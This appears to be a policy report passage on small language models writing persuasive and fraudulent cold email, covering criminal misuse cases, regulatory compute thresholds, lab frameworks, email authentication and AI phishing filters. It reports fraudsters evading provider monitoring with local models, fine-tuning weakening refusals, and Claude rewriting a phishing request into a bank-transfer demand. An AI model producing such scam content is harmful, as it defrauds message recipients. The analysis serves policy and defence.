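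AI developers have reported more specific cases. In June 2025, OpenAI described an operation, probably Cambodian, that used ChatGPT to write and translate cold messages offering high pay for trivial tasks. Victims of this scam end up paying fees. In August 2025, Anthropic reported a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude and other models for writing romance scam messages. These reports confirm that fraudsters use commercial models despite monitoring, but they do not show how many people the messages deceived or whether messages written without AI would have deceived fewer.

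Official fraud figures can't show whether AI has had a substantial effect, because victims report only some crimes and seldom know whether AI wrote the message. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data in which phishing incidents more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT. In 2024, phishing complaints to the FBI fell by about a third. Reported losses from business email compromise also fell slightly, to about $2.8 billion, although losses from internet crime of all kinds rose by a third to $16.6 billion.

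Much of the new outreach is a nuisance but not a crime. In *Laying it on thick*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) describes a sharp increase in emails from people promoting apps, publications and creative hobbies. He says the senders make a point of connecting their projects to the recipient's work, often citing obscure pieces. He infers that they asked an AI agent to find several hundred writers and email each of them. He sees similarities to a recent scam that invites authors to submit their books to huge book clubs that do not exist. Those emails also begin with detailed praise for the author's writing.

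Sloan's account covers only one person's inbox and gives no count of the messages, but it shows the kind of target that has become worth approaching. A moderately known author has published work that a model can compliment and some reason to welcome the attention, but would rarely have been worth an hour of a fraudster's time.

He also objects that the flattery makes it harder for sincere people to write to strangers. By the cost-per-reply formula, if recipients become wary and response rates halve, the cost per reply doubles for everybody. A spammer who pays a fraction of a cent per message can make up for this by sending twice as many, but someone who spends half an hour on each email cannot.

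None of this evidence shows that criminals are using small tuned models. Detectors of AI-written text do not identify the model or its size, and the developers' reports cover only their own services. The best-known criminal example is WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023 and was reportedly a tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks examined newer tools sold under the same name and found that they ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral, both much larger. Their sellers had apparently decided it was easier to adapt a capable existing model than to train a small one.

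The lack of known cases of criminals using local models is only weak evidence that they don't, because developers can't see what a model is used for on a private computer. But criminals still use commercial models, which suggests that monitoring has not driven most of them away. If providers get better at detecting fraud, criminals should find small local models more attractive, even if the models write no better than they do now.

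## What still limits abuse when the model runs on the sender's own machine?

Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor its use, refuse requests, close accounts or push a safety fix to that copy. Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, note that models running offline also lack the provider's limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Some developers forbid abuse in their licences, but a licence is little use against a fraudster the developer cannot identify. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit fraud and spam, while the MIT licence on Microsoft's Phi-4 has no such rule.

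### Why refusals are a weak barrier in any model

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's built-in refusals even when the training data are harmless, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports. But refusals would be a poor defence against deceptive email even if tuning left them intact, because a sales email and a fraudulent one can have the same text. Many of the personalised emails in the Braunschweig exercise were conference invitations that would have been ordinary academic mail if the conferences had existed. Whether such a message is fraudulent depends on who sends it and where the link leads, and the model usually has no information about either. A model that refused to write emails asking strangers to follow a link would be useless to honest salespeople and recruiters.

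Iofinova and colleagues argue that the requests that produce harmful emails are too varied for training to block. When they tried a few such requests on commercial and open models, Claude identified one as phishing but replaced the suspicious link with a request for a bank transfer.

Recognising a bad request does not guarantee a refusal either. Mishra and colleagues found that open models that correctly labelled a request as phishing often still wrote the message when asked. They propose a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. An employer could use one to stop staff from misusing a company model, but a criminal running a model at home would leave it out.

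The provider of a hosted model can see that one account has written to thousands of people under dozens of names, even if each email looks innocent. When senders move to local models, the loss of this monitoring harms society more than the loss of refusals.

### Where the law draws its lines

Lawmakers in Europe and California decide which models need the closest oversight largely by how much computation it took to train them. The table estimates that computation for several models from the earlier experiments, using the political study's formula (6 × parameters × tokens of training text), the models' advertised sizes and their developers' published token counts.

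| Model | Training text (trillion tokens) | Operations | EU systemic-risk line is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 830 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 100 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 12 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.8 | 8.2 × 10^23 | 12 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold was still in the text as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold as technology improves. A 12-billion-parameter model would need about 140 trillion tokens of training text to exceed the threshold, nearly four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3.

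Providers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce systemic risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have a model withdrawn or recalled. A recall would do little about an open-weight model because it cannot reach copies people have already downloaded.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated because dozens of large models would soon pass it. The Commission had not committed to an update. If it raises the threshold, small models that write emails will be even further below it.

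California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 130 times the number used to train Llama 3.1 8B. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes any later fine-tuning, but this makes no practical difference here. Tuning a 12B model for three passes on 5,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each, including the brief, takes about 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of the original training.

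SB 53 also targets larger incidents than email fraud, which does its damage through thousands of smaller thefts. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes theft by false pretences, but only if a frontier model commits it without meaningful human oversight and a single incident costs more than $1 billion or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers with annual revenue below $500 million have lighter duties, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. In its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

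Newer American rules still concentrate on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws that New York and Illinois have passed. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists two further Californian laws on AI audits, neither of which requires developers to be audited. California then announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

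### The EU's lower line

The AI Act also has basic duties for general-purpose models that pose no systemic risk, but these don't address whether a model can write a convincing scam. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets the threshold for these duties at 10^23 operations, for models that can generate language, images or video. Most of the models in the table are above it. Providers must give information to companies that build on the model and have a policy for complying with copyright law, though open-source releases can be exempt from some duties.

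The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model below the compute threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is versatile enough. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how the provider counts operations. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's worked examples. A 3.8B model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, just under the threshold, while a 1B model that used 370,000 GPU-hours took 6.5 × 10^23, well over it.

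The second example matches Meta's published hours for Llama 3.2 1B. An estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens gives less than 7 × 10^22 operations, about a tenth as many. The hours presumably include running the larger models that Meta used as teachers. Llama 3.2 1B, the weakest email writer in the SuperAGI campaigns, can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how the operations are counted.

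### Would a rule for small models help?

A law covering models of roughly 4B to 12B parameters, the sizes that suit cold email best, would apply to Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and most of the other models that people run on laptops, whatever they use them for. It would miss Phi-4, which wrote the Braunschweig emails and has 14B parameters. It would also miss the 1B models, which still drew replies from 4 to 5 per cent of prospects when fully tuned.

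A rule based on training computation would be just as arbitrary. Qwen3 4B took nine times as much computation to train as Gemma 3 4B, yet in the single-email test the fully tuned versions had response rates of 5.4 and 5.6 per cent respectively. A threshold of 10^23 operations would cover Qwen3 4B but not Gemma 3 4B, although Qwen3 4B had the slightly lower response rate.

The best argument for such a rule is that there are far fewer developers than users. Meta reported using about 1.5 million hours of graphics-card time to train Llama 3.1 8B, which would cost about $3 million at $2 an hour. Testing for misuse before release would add little to that cost. Release is also irreversible, so a regulator who waits for evidence of harm can only act on the next model. And because small models keep improving, an exemption that looks harmless for a 12B model released in 2025 may not look harmless for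 one released in 2028.

It is hard to decide what the test should look for, because fraudsters and honest customers both want a model that can write a clear, persuasive message to a stranger. A developer could stop a model from producing false identities unprompted, but removing its ability to write a good invitation would ruin the product. The paperwork would burden universities and small companies most, while existing models would remain available and developers abroad could release new ones. Criminals could also use commercial models, as many already do.

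On balance, the case for regulating persuasive email by model size is weak. Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers focus on overseeing downstream use, partly because customers can also fine-tune closed models. The EU's AI Act already restricts some uses. It has banned harmful AI-based manipulation and deception since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and the ban applies to systems of any size. It adds little against fraudsters, who were already breaking the law, but it could reach companies that openly sell manipulative software.

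### How laboratories treat persuasion

The largest developers also have voluntary frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The company rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion in 2024, the highest rating that still allowed release.

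OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category when it revised its safety framework in April 2025. The framework now covers abilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. The company can enforce those measures on a model it hosts, but they would not carry over to a model that somebody downloads.

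Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. A model that raises the reply rate to cold email by a percentage point or two is far below that threshold.

By late 2026 developers of the largest models also had a legal reason to test for manipulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI signed the code, so in Europe it must assess a risk that it removed from its own framework. According to the European Commission, most relevant providers have signed. But the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it too leaves out small models.

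The frameworks are suited to a world where the largest models are the most persuasive. That is broadly true of untuned models, but the political experiments showed that training and selection can make an 8B model as persuasive as a frontier model from the year before. If a company or a gang did this with a downloaded model, nothing in the frameworks would reveal it.

### Getting into the inbox

A message has to reach the inbox before its wording matters. Email originally had no check on the sender's name, and three later standards added one. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature to each message. DMARC requires the domain verified by SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner tell other mail systems what to do with messages that fail.

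Google and Yahoo made these standards compulsory for bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

| Provider | Who counts as a bulk sender | Authentication | Complaint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | stay under 0.1%, never reach 0.3% |
| Yahoo | no published number | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | under 0.3% |
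| Microsoft | more than 5,000 a day to Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | no published number |

Google and Yahoo also require marketing mail to have a one-click unsubscribe button, and senders must act on it within two days.

Authentication takes an honest company's administrator a few hours, but the complaint limit is harder to meet. If 5,000 Gmail users receive a cold email, 15 spam reports are enough to put the sender at Google's limit of 0.3 per cent. At the fully tuned 12B model's response rate of 6.1 per cent, the same mailing would draw about 305 replies. A campaign could therefore reach the limit even with about twenty times as many replies as complaints. Better writing helps a sender stay under the limit only if it reduces complaints, and none of the experiments counted spam reports.

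Email authentication proves that a message came from the domain it names, so it blocks a fraudster from forging a bank's exact address if the bank has set a strict policy. It does not stop him from registering a similar domain for about $10 and authenticating that. Fraud is even easier for someone who has broken into a real mailbox, because the messages pass every check and come from an address with a good record.

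The volume limits also work better against spam than against spear phishing. A laptop could write an estimated 4,300 emails a day, based on measurements by Iofinova and colleagues, which is below the 5,000 threshold. Google's complaint limit applies to smaller senders too, but the published rules only cover email to personal accounts, so most sales email to company addresses falls outside them. Corporate mail systems apply their own rules, though they also check authentication and the sender's record.

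Delivery limits work mainly by raising the cost of each message. A $10 domain adds one cent per message if it lasts for 1,000 messages before filters block it, and ten cents if it lasts for 100. Ten cents per message is more than the fully tuned 12B model costs to run and, by the earlier break-even figures, enough to make that model more cost-effective than a 1B or 4B one. Quick blocking would make fraudsters send fewer messages but give them a reason to write better ones.

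An honest company has more to lose from a blocked domain, because it may also use that domain for invoices and customer support. Many companies buy separate domains for cold email to protect their ordinary mail, but spammers do this too, so it makes the companies look more like spammers.

### Laws on unsolicited email

The United States allows cold email, while Europe often requires consent first.

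| | Personal address | Employee's work address |
|---|---|---|
| United States (CAN-SPAM Act) | no consent needed | no consent needed |
| European Union (ePrivacy Directive) | consent needed, except for existing customers offered similar products | depends on the country |
| United Kingdom (Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations) | consent needed, with a similar exception | no consent needed for companies; sole traders count as individuals |

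CAN-SPAM, passed in 2003, bans false sender details and misleading subject lines. A commercial message must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and the sender has ten working days to honour a request. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per email. Recipients cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on government agencies and internet providers.

In Europe, tailoring adds legal work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a named person's work address is personal data, and so is a profile compiled from web pages. A sender needs a lawful basis for collecting either. If the information came from somewhere other than the recipient, the sender must generally say where, no later than in the first message. Recipients also have an absolute right to stop the use of their data for direct marketing. The UK has kept nearly the same rules. A company that uses a small model to research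 10,000 Europeans has these duties to each of them, and compliance could cost far more than the $71 for running the campaign with the 12B model.

Fraudsters ignore email law because they are already committing a more serious crime, often from another country and under a false name. The law does more to limit nuisance email from real companies with an address and a bank account. It also gives providers grounds to sue large spammers and shut down their equipment. But a sender who breaks the law pays only if he is caught, while complying adds an expense to every campaign.

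### Filters that read the message

Filters have long looked for the same text arriving in many mailboxes. A model that writes a new message for each person removes that clue, although the links, domains and servers may still repeat. Judging a single message by its wording is harder than spotting repeated text. In a test in Braunschweig, a commercial filter flagged just one of nearly 4,000 emails.

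Language models can also detect phishing. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90 per cent of the phishing emails with few false alarms. It also caught several that people had taken for harmless. Cheap models help too, since a mail provider can run one on its own machines without sending private mail elsewhere.

False alarms become the main problem at the scale of a real inbox. Let π be the share of messages that are phishing, d the share of phishing the filter catches and f the share of honest messages it flags by mistake. Then

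share of flagged messages that are phishing = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Mishra and colleagues used five open models to label 70,015 requests, about half of which were phishing, as phishing or harmless. The models missed between 0.8 and 4 per cent of the phishing requests and wrongly flagged 5 to 26 per cent of the harmless ones. If a filter had the same error rates on email and one message in a hundred was phishing, most flagged messages would be harmless. Only 16 per cent would be phishing with Gemma 2 27B, which had the lowest rate of false alarms, and under 4 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B.

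These rates may be too pessimistic for email, because the test used requests to a model instead of received messages, and many of the harmless requests were about phishing, such as how to spot a fake web address. The rates are too optimistic in another respect. A majority vote of the same five models decided nearly all the answers that counted as correct, so the test would miss mistakes that most of them shared. A classifier trained for the purpose reached 98 per cent accuracy. If it was wrong equally often on phishing and harmless text, about 36 per cent of what it flagged would be phishing under the same assumptions.

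Honest cold email is the mail that filters are most likely to catch by mistake, because it comes from an unfamiliar address, contains personal details and asks for a click or a reply. A provider can reduce the harm by adding a warning instead of blocking the message, or by treating the text as one signal among many. It may be more productive to check facts outside the text, such as how old the sending domain is and whether it belongs to the organisation named in the signature.

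Detecting that a machine wrote a message would reveal little about whether it is abusive, since honest senders use models too. The EU nevertheless wants AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which this duty applies to certain providers whose systems were already on the market. But someone running an open model can use software that adds no mark. Iofinova and colleagues also doubt that marks hidden in the choice of words can work in email, because short messages contain too little text for a reliable signal.

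### When a tailored message proves nothing

Recipients can also protect themselves by no longer trusting signs that are now easy to fake. A carefully tailored email used to suggest that the sender had spent time on it and had some reason to think it worthwhile. Suppose 20 of every 100 cold emails come from people with something relevant to offer. If 80 per cent of those senders tailor their messages and only 10 per cent of the others do, then 16 of the 24 tailored emails are worth reading. Once everyone tailors, that falls to 20 in 100, and recipients can no longer use tailoring to pick out the relevant emails.

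In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured something close to this in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and a price. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. The average score rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 after March 2024.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, it was equivalent to a cut of about $15. Scores had also become more spread out, so one standard deviation covered more points on the scale. The value of each point therefore fell more steeply, by 64 per cent, from about $9.20 to $3.30.

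Employers had good reason to lose interest in tailoring. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job well. But among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time. Tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The combined loss to workers and employers was only 1 per cent, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing.

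Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers' behaviour changed when the platform launched its writing tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in keywords between letter and job post, in more than 5 million applications. The correlation between tailoring and getting a response from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still tailored their letters by hand lost much of the benefit. Employers relied more on workers' track records, whose correlation with responses rose by 22 per cent.

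Both studies used data from the same platform, so they are not fully independent. The problem is probably worse for cold email. An employer who posts a job wants to hire somebody, and Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires. Recipients of cold email didn't ask for it and can ignore all of it. If tailoring stops helping them choose, many may stop reading messages from strangers.

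Honest senders have the most to lose if they had little to recommend them besides the effort they put into a message, as with a student writing to a researcher or a new company without known customers. Established senders can rely on their names, but others may need an introduction from someone the recipient trusts, or a channel that charges for access. LinkedIn already sells a limited number of credits for messaging strangers and returns a credit when the recipient responds, so senders who get the fewest responses pay the most per message.

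Recipients may still see some sign of effort. Cui and colleagues found that most workers sent the AI tool's draft with little or no change. When the same worker spent longer editing, the chance of a job offer rose by 0.29 percentage points for each standard deviation of editing time, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may have edited most carefully for the jobs that suited them best, so editing may explain only part of the increase.
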